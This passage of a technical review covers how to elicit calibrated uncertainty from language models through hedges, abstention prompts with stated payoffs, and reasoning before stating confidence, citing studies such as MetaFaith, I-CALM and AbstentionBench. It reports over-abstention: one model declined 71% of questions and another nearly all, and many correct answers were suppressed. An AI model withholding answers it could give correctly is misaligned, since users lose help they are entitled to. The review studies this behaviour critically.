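A model that always sounds certain ($d = 1$) scores 0.5. But a model that expresses the same moderate doubt in every sentence ($d = 0.5$) scores 0.75, even though its hedges don't indicate which claims are less reliable.

### What MetaFaith achieved

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which covered general facts, science, mathematics, common sense and questions with no answer. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The models often expressed almost no doubt even when their repeated answers to the same question varied widely.

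The team then added generic instructions to express uncertainty, testing four versions that included a direct request and a request to hedge as a person would. The choice of version hardly mattered. With the best prompt for each model on each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. These figures are generous because the team chose the prompts using the same results, yet they are still not far above the 0.5 that a model would score by always sounding certain.

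The researchers tried 12 prompting strategies on five models, including worked examples, personas, promised rewards and permission to use filler words. The better ones raised a model's average score by up to about 0.08 over the direct request, but none helped with every model and dataset. Fact-and-Reflection, a prompt designed to bring confidence into line with accuracy, reduced scores that had all been above 0.5 to below 0.3.

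MetaFaith is a method for writing better instructions. It uses a master prompt to have GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft another model's system instruction, a text placed before the user's question. The most successful drafts describe that model as having high metacognitive sensitivity, meaning it is good at telling when it is likely to be right, and add examples of hedging language. The description doesn't have to be accurate, because its only purpose is to change how the model writes.

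These instructions raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 over no instruction and by up to 0.24 over the direct request, with little change in accuracy. Twenty differently worded drafts gave nearly the same results, an unusual strength for a prompting method. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from the direct request 83% of the time.

MetaFaith's headline result is an improvement in faithfulness of "up to 61%". This appears to be the relative increase in cMFG in the most favourable case. A rise of 0.30 from a starting score of about 0.49 would be 61%, although Liu and colleagues don't state the baseline. The figure doesn't mean that wrong answers fell by 61%, or that 61% of hedges became faithful.

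It is also unclear how much mentioning metacognition in the prompt contributes. On PopQA, GPT-4o Mini scored 0.57 with the direct request, 0.75 with the full method, and just under 0.69 when the researchers kept the examples of hedging but removed every mention of metacognition. Across the four models in this test, the version without those mentions produced between half and three quarters of the full method's gain over the direct request.

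A more serious concern is that a higher cMFG score can come from hedging more on every answer as well as from hedging in the right places, and only the latter helps a gate. The highest score in the same test was 0.75, exactly what a model could get by sounding half-sure about everything, though the tested models surely weren't that uniform.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

All of these scores are based on how people interpret hedges, but a model might use hedges differently. If it wrote "perhaps" only for claims that it repeats nine times out of ten, an operator could learn that and set the threshold accordingly.

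Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility in May 2026 on 13 models and 11 datasets. They define the marker internal confidence of a hedge $E$ as the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge:

$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{|S_E|}\sum_{s \in S_E}\mathrm{conf}(s)$$

$S_E$ is the set of sentences with the hedge $E$, for one model on one dataset. Internal confidence in a sentence again comes from repeated answers and is 1 minus the share that contradict the sentence. The absence of a hedge also counts as a marker. If a model writes "I think" in 40 sentences about history and its confidence in them averages 0.72, then "I think" has a value of 0.72 for that model on that dataset.

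Seven metrics describe how stable these values are. Two of them use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| What the metric measures | Lowest and highest of the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error when a hedge's value comes from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Average error when the value comes from another dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation in one hedge's value across datasets | 0.11 to 0.40 |
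| Variation among different hedges within a dataset | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Correlation between the rankings of hedges on two datasets | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between a hedge's value and accuracy across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation between a hedge's value and cMFG across datasets | −0.66 to 0.68 |

A hedge's meaning is fairly stable across questions of the same kind but less stable across different kinds. For GPT-5, the value learned for a hedge on one dataset differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.11 on average within that dataset and by 0.26 on others. Difficulty seems to be part of the reason. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's value and accuracy was above 0.6, so the same words tend to go with more consistent answers on easy datasets than on hard ones.

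Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges drifted much less, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but they also had almost the same value as one another, with a variation of only 0.08 within a dataset. A hedge can hardly drift far if "probably" and "possibly" mean about the same thing. The model also had the least consistent ranking of hedges, with a correlation of 0.32 between datasets.

Most of the other models ranked their hedges quite consistently, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the ranking correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. An operator could reasonably use the presence of a hedge as a signal, but a threshold between "probably" and "possibly" would be far less safe.

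The same study offers some evidence about MetaFaith. When a metacognitive instruction replaced a generic one, the values of different hedges moved closer together in all four models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the variation within a dataset dropped from 0.29 to 0.13. The instruction may well make wording fit human expectations better, as intended, but individual hedges became less informative about the model's own confidence.

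### Doubt that nobody asked for

Most users give no instruction about uncertainty, so they see only the doubt that the chatbot expresses by default. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of a long-running test. For the report, staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. One of the five criteria for assessing the answers was transparency, which included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limits.

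Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive political questions. The weak answers often lacked a necessary qualification. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, or gave old information as current.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news account of the findings, gives examples. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, which had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly said 2025 on some days and wrongly said 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said their tone was equally confident whether the answer was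 right or out of date.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, had found much the same earlier in the year with more than 22,000 prompts about public services. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the chatbots rarely admitted they didn't know and tried to answer every query. Both projects show that a missing hedge is poor evidence that an answer is safe, though neither tests what a well-written instruction could achieve.

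### When repeated answers agree on an error

Faithfulness can catch errors like the one in the football question. If a chatbot answers 2022 one day and 2025 the next, repeated sampling may expose the inconsistency, and a faithful answer would include a hedge. A superseded allowance is harder, because a model that learned only the old figure may repeat it every time, and faithfulness doesn't catch consistent errors.

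Even perfectly faithful wording would thus have the same faults as sampling agreement. Tao and colleagues found that agreement among GPT-5 Mini's answers had an AUROC of 0.726 on SimpleQA and 0.708 on NQ-Open. At about that level, the gate that Yona and colleagues simulated had to discard half of the correct answers.

The faithfulness score can also penalize justified doubt. A model may give the same birth year every time and still add "I'm not certain", because it tends to be unreliable about obscure people. If that caution reflects what the model learned in training, the hedge is useful, but the score counts it as a mismatch. Something similar may have happened on SimpleQA, where GPT-5 Mini's hedges ranked its answers better than sampling did (0.808 against 0.726), though refusals could account for some of the difference.

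Liu and colleagues chose sampling agreement as their estimate of a model's internal uncertainty partly because it matched how decisive the model's wording was. They had tried other estimates but left them out of the main experiments because they matched decisiveness poorly. A model's faithfulness score (cMFG) therefore depends on which estimate of its uncertainty the researcher accepts. Faithfulness was also not reliably related to calibration to the truth. For most of the 16 models, cMFG correlated only weakly with expected calibration error (ECE) across datasets, and for several, cMFG was lower where accuracy was higher.

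## Asking the model to abstain

An instruction to abstain lets the model decide whether an answer is good enough to give. Software can easily handle an "I don't know" because there is no threshold to fit.

The model can err by answering when it should have abstained or by abstaining on a question it would have got right. A model that declines every question never gives a wrong answer, but it is useless. Describing a prompt's effect therefore requires two figures, the number of wrong answers it prevented and the number of right answers it suppressed.

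### Three ways to ask

The simplest prompt is "If you don't know, say so." This leaves the model to decide how unsure it must be before abstaining, and the instruction may have no effect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

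A prompt can also offer abstention as an answer, for example by asking "true, false or unknown?" instead of "true or false?" This makes the reply easy to parse, but the extra option may change how the model answers.

The most precise design states a scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

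$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

An operator who wants answers only when $p$ is above some threshold $t$ can set the cost to $c = t/(1-t)$. Answering then beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; p\,(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; p > t$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a confidence threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the middle case, but their formula gives 3. In a prompt, the rule might read: "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure. A wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one gains 1, and 'I don't know' scores 0."

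| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The "no penalty" column describes most tests of language models, and Kalai and colleagues think this is a large part of why models guess when they are unsure. Without a penalty, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On such a test, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who compete on these scores have a reason to train models to guess.

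They propose stating the threshold in the instructions of established tests, as some school examinations do. One model can then be the best at every threshold, whereas under hidden penalties, a model that abstains often and one that rarely does will each win at different penalties. The proposal seems a sensible way to change developers' incentives, but it doesn't imply that a current model will follow the rule when an operator pastes it into a prompt.

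### Whether stated penalties change anything

The derivation implies that a model following the rule should answer fewer questions as the penalty rises. To test this, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty in the prompt from 0.1 to 100 points. They used a set of graduate-level science questions, a set of school mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, and also asked the models how confident they were.

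At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. Judging by their own stated confidence, nearly all the models should have abstained on the hard questions most of the time, but they answered almost everything. Their stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

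Wang and colleagues then had software decide whether to abstain, discarding an answer if the model's stated confidence was below the threshold for the penalty in force. For penalties of 10 and above on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5 Mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.537 to −0.087 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. All ten models in the comparison improved. The stated confidence evidently contained information that the models didn't use when deciding for themselves whether to answer.

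But much of the improvement probably came from abstaining more often, and only some of it from picking the right questions to abstain on. A program that abstained on every question would score exactly 0, and none of the ten models reached 0 even when software applied the rule. GPT-5 Nano came closest, at −0.004, and it also stated the lowest average confidence (51%), so the rule presumably blocked nearly all of its answers.

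### Paying the model to abstain

In these tests abstaining always earned 0. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, offered points for it. Their prompt has three parts. It asks for a confidence along with the answer, announces the payoffs, and adds five short principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. With a payoff of $\alpha$ for a right answer, $-\beta$ for a wrong one and $\gamma$ for abstaining, the break-even point moves to

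$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

which is 1.4 / 2, or 70%, for these values. The points exist only in the wording of the prompt, and nothing in the model changes as a result of them.

Whenever the model abstained, a second prompt made it give its best guess. This shows whether abstaining avoided a wrong answer or lost a right one. The table gives the results per 100 questions on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. The counts are rounded from I-CALM's published coverage and error rates, and the model abstained on the remaining questions.

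| | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 45 right, 52 wrong | 56 right, 44 wrong | 31 right, 66 wrong |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23 right, 6 wrong | 48 right, 23 wrong | almost no answers |
| Software threshold on stated confidence | 38 right, 18 wrong | 47 right, 23 wrong | 19 right, 26 wrong |
| I-CALM prompt | 36 right, 20 wrong | 48 right, 23 wrong | 22 right, 23 wrong |

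Given the same permission to abstain, GPT-5 Mini abstained on 71% of questions, Gemini on 30% and Llama on 99.8%. If an operator wrote that permission for one of these models and later switched to another, the system would abstain much more or much less often.

GPT-5 Mini's abstentions were far from random, however. If it had withheld answers at random, 53% of the remaining answers would still have been wrong, the same share as without the instruction, but only 22% were. Allowing it to abstain prevented most of the errors but also removed about half of the correct answers. That trade-off might be worthwhile for a medical question but not for a pub quiz.

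The I-CALM prompt brought GPT-5 Mini back from this extreme, to 56% coverage. To measure whether abstentions fall in the right places, Zong and colleagues subtract the share of right answers that the model withholds from the share of wrong answers that it withholds:

$$J = P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{right})$$

A $J$ of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. At the same coverage, Zong and colleagues report that their prompt improves $J$ by 28.7% on average over a software threshold on the model's stated confidence. That average combines a loss of 8% for GPT-5 Mini with gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, an old and small model. The gain for Gemini is hard to see in the table, where the two methods differ by about one answer in 100. $J$ also depends on how well the model guesses when the second prompt forces it to, and no user would see those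 guesses.

Comparing versions of the prompt gives better evidence that it works. Zong and colleagues tested three versions on 15 combinations of model and dataset. The first had only a penalty, the second added the reward for abstaining, and the third, the full prompt, also added the principles. The full prompt had the highest $J$ in 14 of the 15 combinations. So the wording made abstention more selective as well as more frequent, and the effect wasn't confined to one model.

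Removing parts of the prompt also changed how often GPT-5 Mini answered. Coverage was 56% with the full prompt, 76% without the payoffs and 68% without the principles. It fell to 25% when the researchers removed only the request for a confidence score. Someone who removes that request could therefore more than halve the number of answers without meaning to.

The size of the payoffs mattered much less than it should have. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should move the break-even point from 70% to over 99%, but GPT-5 Mini withheld 48% of its wrong answers at the lower penalty and 47% at the higher one. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found. Zong and colleagues did see more abstention with a penalty of 1 than with no penalty, so models seem to respond to the mention of a penalty but not to its size.

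Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points, while a right answer still earned 1, increased the share of wrong answers that GPT-5 Mini withheld to 78%. But abstaining always scores higher under that rule, so the model should have withheld every answer, and it still gave about two thirds of the answers it had right. Operators can use stated payoffs to make a model abstain more or less often, but they need to test how much its behaviour changes.

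### Questions that have no answer

Every PopQA question has a correct answer, but in ordinary use people also ask questions that leave out information needed to answer them. For example, someone might ask how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is prescribed per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Even a model that can correctly answer many other questions about the drug has to abstain here.

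*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, lack necessary details, or have an unclear intention. Others ask for opinions or for facts that may have changed since training. The team made some of the mathematics and science problems by deleting necessary information from ordinary test questions. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise also counts as abstaining.

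Across 20 models, recall ranged from near-perfect on a set of "known unknowns" to near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. No model was best on every set. Size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights had about the same average recall. More accurate models didn't reliably abstain better either. They did on school mathematics problems with missing information, but they did worse on questions whose answers had changed since training.

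Training for reasoning made two models abstain 24% less well on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy improved. They often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. This may be partly because their training rewards correct final answers, which gives them little practice with problems that have no answer.

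A system prompt describing when the model should abstain raised abstention recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing much unnecessary abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend it as a practical measure but doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. Their caution seems right, because a list of situations can prompt a model to check for missing details but can't reveal that a fact has changed since the model was trained.

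The study's results may not hold for newer systems. It tested models including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its two reasoning models were early open ones. The automatic judge that decided whether a reply counted as an abstention agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models don't mean much. But the judge's errors can't explain the gap between near-perfect and near-zero recall, so a model's record on one kind of unanswerable question is a poor guide to how it will handle another.

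### What an "unknown" option costs

An operator who follows the advice to make abstention easy might add "unknown" to every list of answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on logic problems where the model reads premises and decides whether a conclusion is true or false. All 1,000 problems in the main test, 500 from each of two sets, had a definite answer. The last column below is what remains after subtracting right answers and abstentions.

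| | Right, true/false only | Right, with "unknown" | Abstained | Wrong, true/false only | Wrong, with "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 21.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 38.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 23.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
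| GPT-5.4 Nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 12.0% | 5.4% |

On average, the models answered "unknown" to 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by almost 20 points. When the researchers removed that option and ran the same problems again, about 66% of the new answers were right, compared with 50% for blind guessing. When asked to explain their abstentions, the models described the problem as objectively unanswerable, rather than too hard for them, in at least 94.6% of cases.

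Replacing "unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When a model had abstained on a problem, it abstained again on all three further attempts 66% of the time, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Ling and colleagues conclude that models have learned to imitate the surface of abstention, and that this habit comes from instruction-following training. Some models had already reached the correct answer in their reasoning before they abstained.

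This is good evidence that a prompt can make a model abstain, but Ling and colleagues probably overstate how much the models knew. On questions with two possible answers, a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 66%. The models also abstained on problems that were harder than average, since accuracy on the whole set was 79.4%.

Both sets of logic problems also include some, left out of the main test, for which "unknown" is the correct answer because the premises don't settle the question. The models chose "unknown" much more often on those. A model that chooses it in the main test may therefore be making a claim about the premises, which would be a logical error rather than an abstention. That would also explain why nearly all the models' explanations blamed the problem.

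Whether the option to abstain did harm depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Averaged over the six rows, the option removed about 15 wrong answers and 20 right ones per 100 problems. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the total score falls from about 59 to 54. If it loses 3 points, the score rises from about 17 to 42, so the supposed over-abstention was the better policy. The prompt didn't state a penalty, so the models had no information about which case applied.

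On four-option tests, the same change had little effect. Models abstained on 0.2% to 2.5% of questions in science, medicine and general knowledge, and on at most 7.4% in logical reasoning. Among the instruction-trained models in Google's Gemma family, the effect was also smaller in larger models. All three commercial models in the table are small, inexpensive versions, so a leading model might well behave better.

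### Leaving the decision to software

The evidence suggests that prompt wording can change a model's abstention rate greatly, but unpredictably. One sentence brought GPT-5 Mini's rate to 71% and Llama's to nearly 100%, while raising a penalty a hundredfold had no effect. The choice of which cases to decline was more consistent. Apart from Llama, which declined nearly everything, the models that abstained more under these prompts usually got a larger share of their remaining answers right, though they still withheld many correct answers and gave many wrong ones.

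Abstention methods can be compared fairly only at the same abstention rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions where its confidence was highest, so these figures don't show which model is better at abstaining.

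At a fixed coverage $c$, the error rate among the answers can improve in only two ways. The model can produce better answers, or it can withhold a larger share of bad ones. If the model would get a share $r_0$ of all questions wrong, and a share $G$ of the withheld answers are wrong, then with the answers themselves unchanged the error rate is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0 - (1-c)\,G}{c}$$

If a system would get 40 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 30 answers at random, on average 12 of those 30 will be wrong and the error rate among the remaining 70 will stay at 40%. If 24 of the 30 withheld answers are wrong, the error rate among the remaining 70 drops to 16 / 70, or 23%.

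Zhang and colleagues studied models that developers had trained to abstain, which is a stronger intervention than a prompt. One such training method, TruthRL, rewards correct answers, gives nothing for abstentions and penalises errors. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the original models would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which the trained models abstained. Software that withheld the original models' answers when repeated answers differed too much in meaning reached 84.6% while answering the same share of questions. When the software instead used a cruder signal, the probability of the answer's tokens, it reached only 59.5%. Training improved the models' answers, but the trained models were no better at choosing which to withhold than software with a good signal.

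An operator can also change the software threshold in a moment, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage. Zhang and colleagues didn't test prompts, but the prompting results suggest the same design, in which the model supplies an answer and a signal of its uncertainty, and code decides what to release.

Moving the decision to abstain into code doesn't make the model's stated confidence any more reliable. In the PopQA test, a threshold on GPT-5 Mini's stated confidence let through 56 of every 100 answers, and 18 of those 56 were wrong.

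## Asking the model to reason before it concludes

Asking a model to reason before it states its confidence might help in two ways. It might produce a more accurate number, which matters because a threshold in code is only as reliable as the number it is applied to. The reasoning might also contain doubts that the final answer leaves out, which software could look for. A model might provide one of these benefits without the other. It could reach an accurate 60% through text that sounds confident throughout, or write "wait, that may be wrong" a dozen times and then state 95%.

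### Evidence that reasoning improves the number

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion weights. In a single prompt, they asked each model to work out an answer, reason about how sure it was, and pick one of ten confidence bands from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two factual and four drawn from multiple-choice tests. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC than its ordinary counterpart.

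The factual questions are the better test, because reasoning does little for accuracy on them, so better calibration can't simply come from better answers. On one of these sets, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and the ordinary GLM-4 got 64%, but GLM-Z1 still had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

All three exceptions involved AUROC on multiple-choice tests. The ordinary models tended to output 95% confidence when the answer they had reached was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to choose the closest one. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage. A gate could use the difference, but it would disappear on open-ended questions.

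The main tables also give identical figures in every column for QwQ and for Qwen3 in its thinking mode. One of these rows is probably a copying error, so six of the 36 comparisons are in doubt, but the results for the other four reasoning models support the same conclusion.

To trace the source of the gain, the researchers edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1. They then had the model answer and state its confidence again, with the edited text in its context. These are the results on TriviaQA:

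| Reasoning in the context | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Exploring alternatives and going back over them mattered most. Without these steps, reasoning left the model as badly calibrated as no reasoning at all. The model's discussion of its own confidence made little difference. An operator should therefore probably ask the model to look for rival answers and check them, rather than to reflect on how confident it is. This may not apply to every task, since the short debate that Hsiao added to a judging prompt barely changed calibration.

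Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident, but its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than before. It now stated almost only 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were mostly right. This is an improvement for a gate with a fitted threshold. However, GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, and it may have been able to answer many of the questions itself and removed doubt more thoroughly from the correct answers.

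Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at every tenth of its length and asked for a confidence estimate each time. The reasoning models' estimates generally improved steadily as the reasoning got longer. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and some ended up worse calibrated than before they wrote anything.

The team added three worked examples of R1-Distill's exploratory reasoning to the prompts of three ordinary models. All three models became better calibrated and better at ranking their answers on both factual sets, which is the most useful result for someone who can only write prompts. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

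### Reasoning compared with repeated sampling

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used the same R1-Distill model to compare stated confidence with semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Software samples several answers to a question, another model groups the ones that mean the same thing, and the score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{k} q_k \ln q_k$$

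where $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If seven give one city, two another and one a third, it is about 0.80, and with ten different cities it reaches 2.30. Higher entropy suggests a less reliable answer.

To control the amount of reasoning, the researchers cut the model off at a fixed number of tokens. If it stopped early, they added "Wait," to make it continue. Across 270 questions, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens. Stated confidence nearly matched semantic entropy after about 200 tokens on factual questions and about 3,500 on mathematics.

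Ten short answers also use tokens, so Podolak and Verma ran a second comparison at roughly equal budgets:

| | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts: stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts: semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics: stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
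| Mathematics: stated confidence after reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics: semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy is better at flagging wrong answers for the same compute, but reasoning gives much better answers in mathematics. The two AUROCs also describe different sets of answers, because the model produced the ten samples without reasoning. An operator who wanted both the better answers and the entropy would need the model to reason in every sample, which would take several times the compute.

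Podolak and Verma think reasoning works as a kind of sampling, in which the model writes out several candidate answers and the final percentage summarises how much they varied. As evidence, they report that a separate model given only the reasoning text could reconstruct a similar confidence. They also conclude that the model has no hidden information about its own uncertainty. The experiment can't establish this, because a model could hold such information without expressing it as a number.

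### When longer reasoning makes things worse

The same R1-Distill model looks less reliable on harder factual questions. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared it with the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, a pair that Yoon and colleagues had also tested. On competition mathematics, the reasoning model had an ECE of 0.240, against 0.752 for the ordinary model. On SimpleQA, the reasoning model's ECE was the higher of the two, at 0.702 against 0.623.

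R1-Distill also left only 76 questions unanswered across SimpleQA and a second factual test, compared with 2,492 for Qwen2.5-32B, with little gain in accuracy. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training weakened abstention. Zeng and colleagues measured calibration only on attempted questions, and Qwen2.5-32B had presumably skipped many of the hardest ones, so some of the apparent harm to calibration may come from comparing different questions. The problem may also be smaller in larger models, since DeepSeek's full-sized R1 was better calibrated on SimpleQA than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

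Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) make the strongest claim against longer reasoning in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked models to supply them for 300 test statements. In a second test, they asked models how strong the evidence was that various substances and exposures cause cancer, and compared the answers with the ratings of the International Agency for Research on Cancer.

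Gemini 2.5 Flash lets an operator limit how many tokens it spends on reasoning. With no reasoning tokens, it matched the climate scientists' label 41.7% of the time. Budgets of 64 to 192 tokens raised this to at most 45.0%, but it fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure is uncertain by about 5 or 6 points either way, so the early gain could easily be noise. The increase in overconfidence looks more convincing because it appeared on both tests. Overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% on the climate statements as the budget went from 0 to 384 tokens, and from 15.6% to 35.6% on the cancer ratings as it went from 0 to 320.

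Search had a much larger effect than reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 48.7% of the climate labels on its own and 89.3% with a search engine. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence limits performance more than reasoning does. But the reports are public and print the confidence label right after each statement, and the study describes no check for whether the search found the labelled sentences. The 89.3% may therefore reflect looking up answers more than weighing evidence.

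This test also differs from the others in that the model estimates how confident a panel of experts was in a statement, not how confident it is in its own reply. A model could be wrong about the experts and still have low confidence in its estimate. The results show that longer reasoning can push a judgement towards certainty, which is worrying, but they aren't direct evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers.

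### What could reconcile the results

One plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when the model can test its answer against information it already has. It can substitute a solution back into an equation, and on a trivia question it may recall a rival name and find a reason to reject it. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill's confidence in the answer Cleisthenes rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

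Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, or reveal how many studies support a claim about rainfall. In such cases, more reasoning can only add arguments for an answer already in the context. This would explain why R1-Distill was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart on TriviaQA, where it got 73% right, but worse on SimpleQA, where it got 7% right. Both are sets of factual questions, so the distinction between "reasoning tasks" and "factual tasks" is too coarse. The important difference seems to be whether the model has learned enough to detect its own errors.

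Once a model has done some reasoning, more of it matters less. Podolak and Verma saw their largest gain in the first few hundred tokens. When Yoon and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue past where they would have stopped, calibration didn't reliably improve. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on ConfidenceBench, where standard effort beat low effort but high effort brought no further gain. Operators who can set the amount of reasoning should therefore test a few settings on the actual task rather than assume that the highest is the safest.

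### Confidence before and after reasoning

A request for confidence can come before the model reasons or after it has answered. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that these are estimates of two different quantities. For a question $x$, reasoning $z$ and answer $\hat{y}$, with $c = 1$ if the answer is right, they are

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

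The first is the chance that the model will solve the problem at all, and the second is the chance that this particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six out of ten attempts. Before it reasons, 60% is the right number every time. Afterwards, an ideal estimate would be 100% for the six correct answers and 0% for the other four. If both estimates are sound, the second must average out to the first over many attempts:

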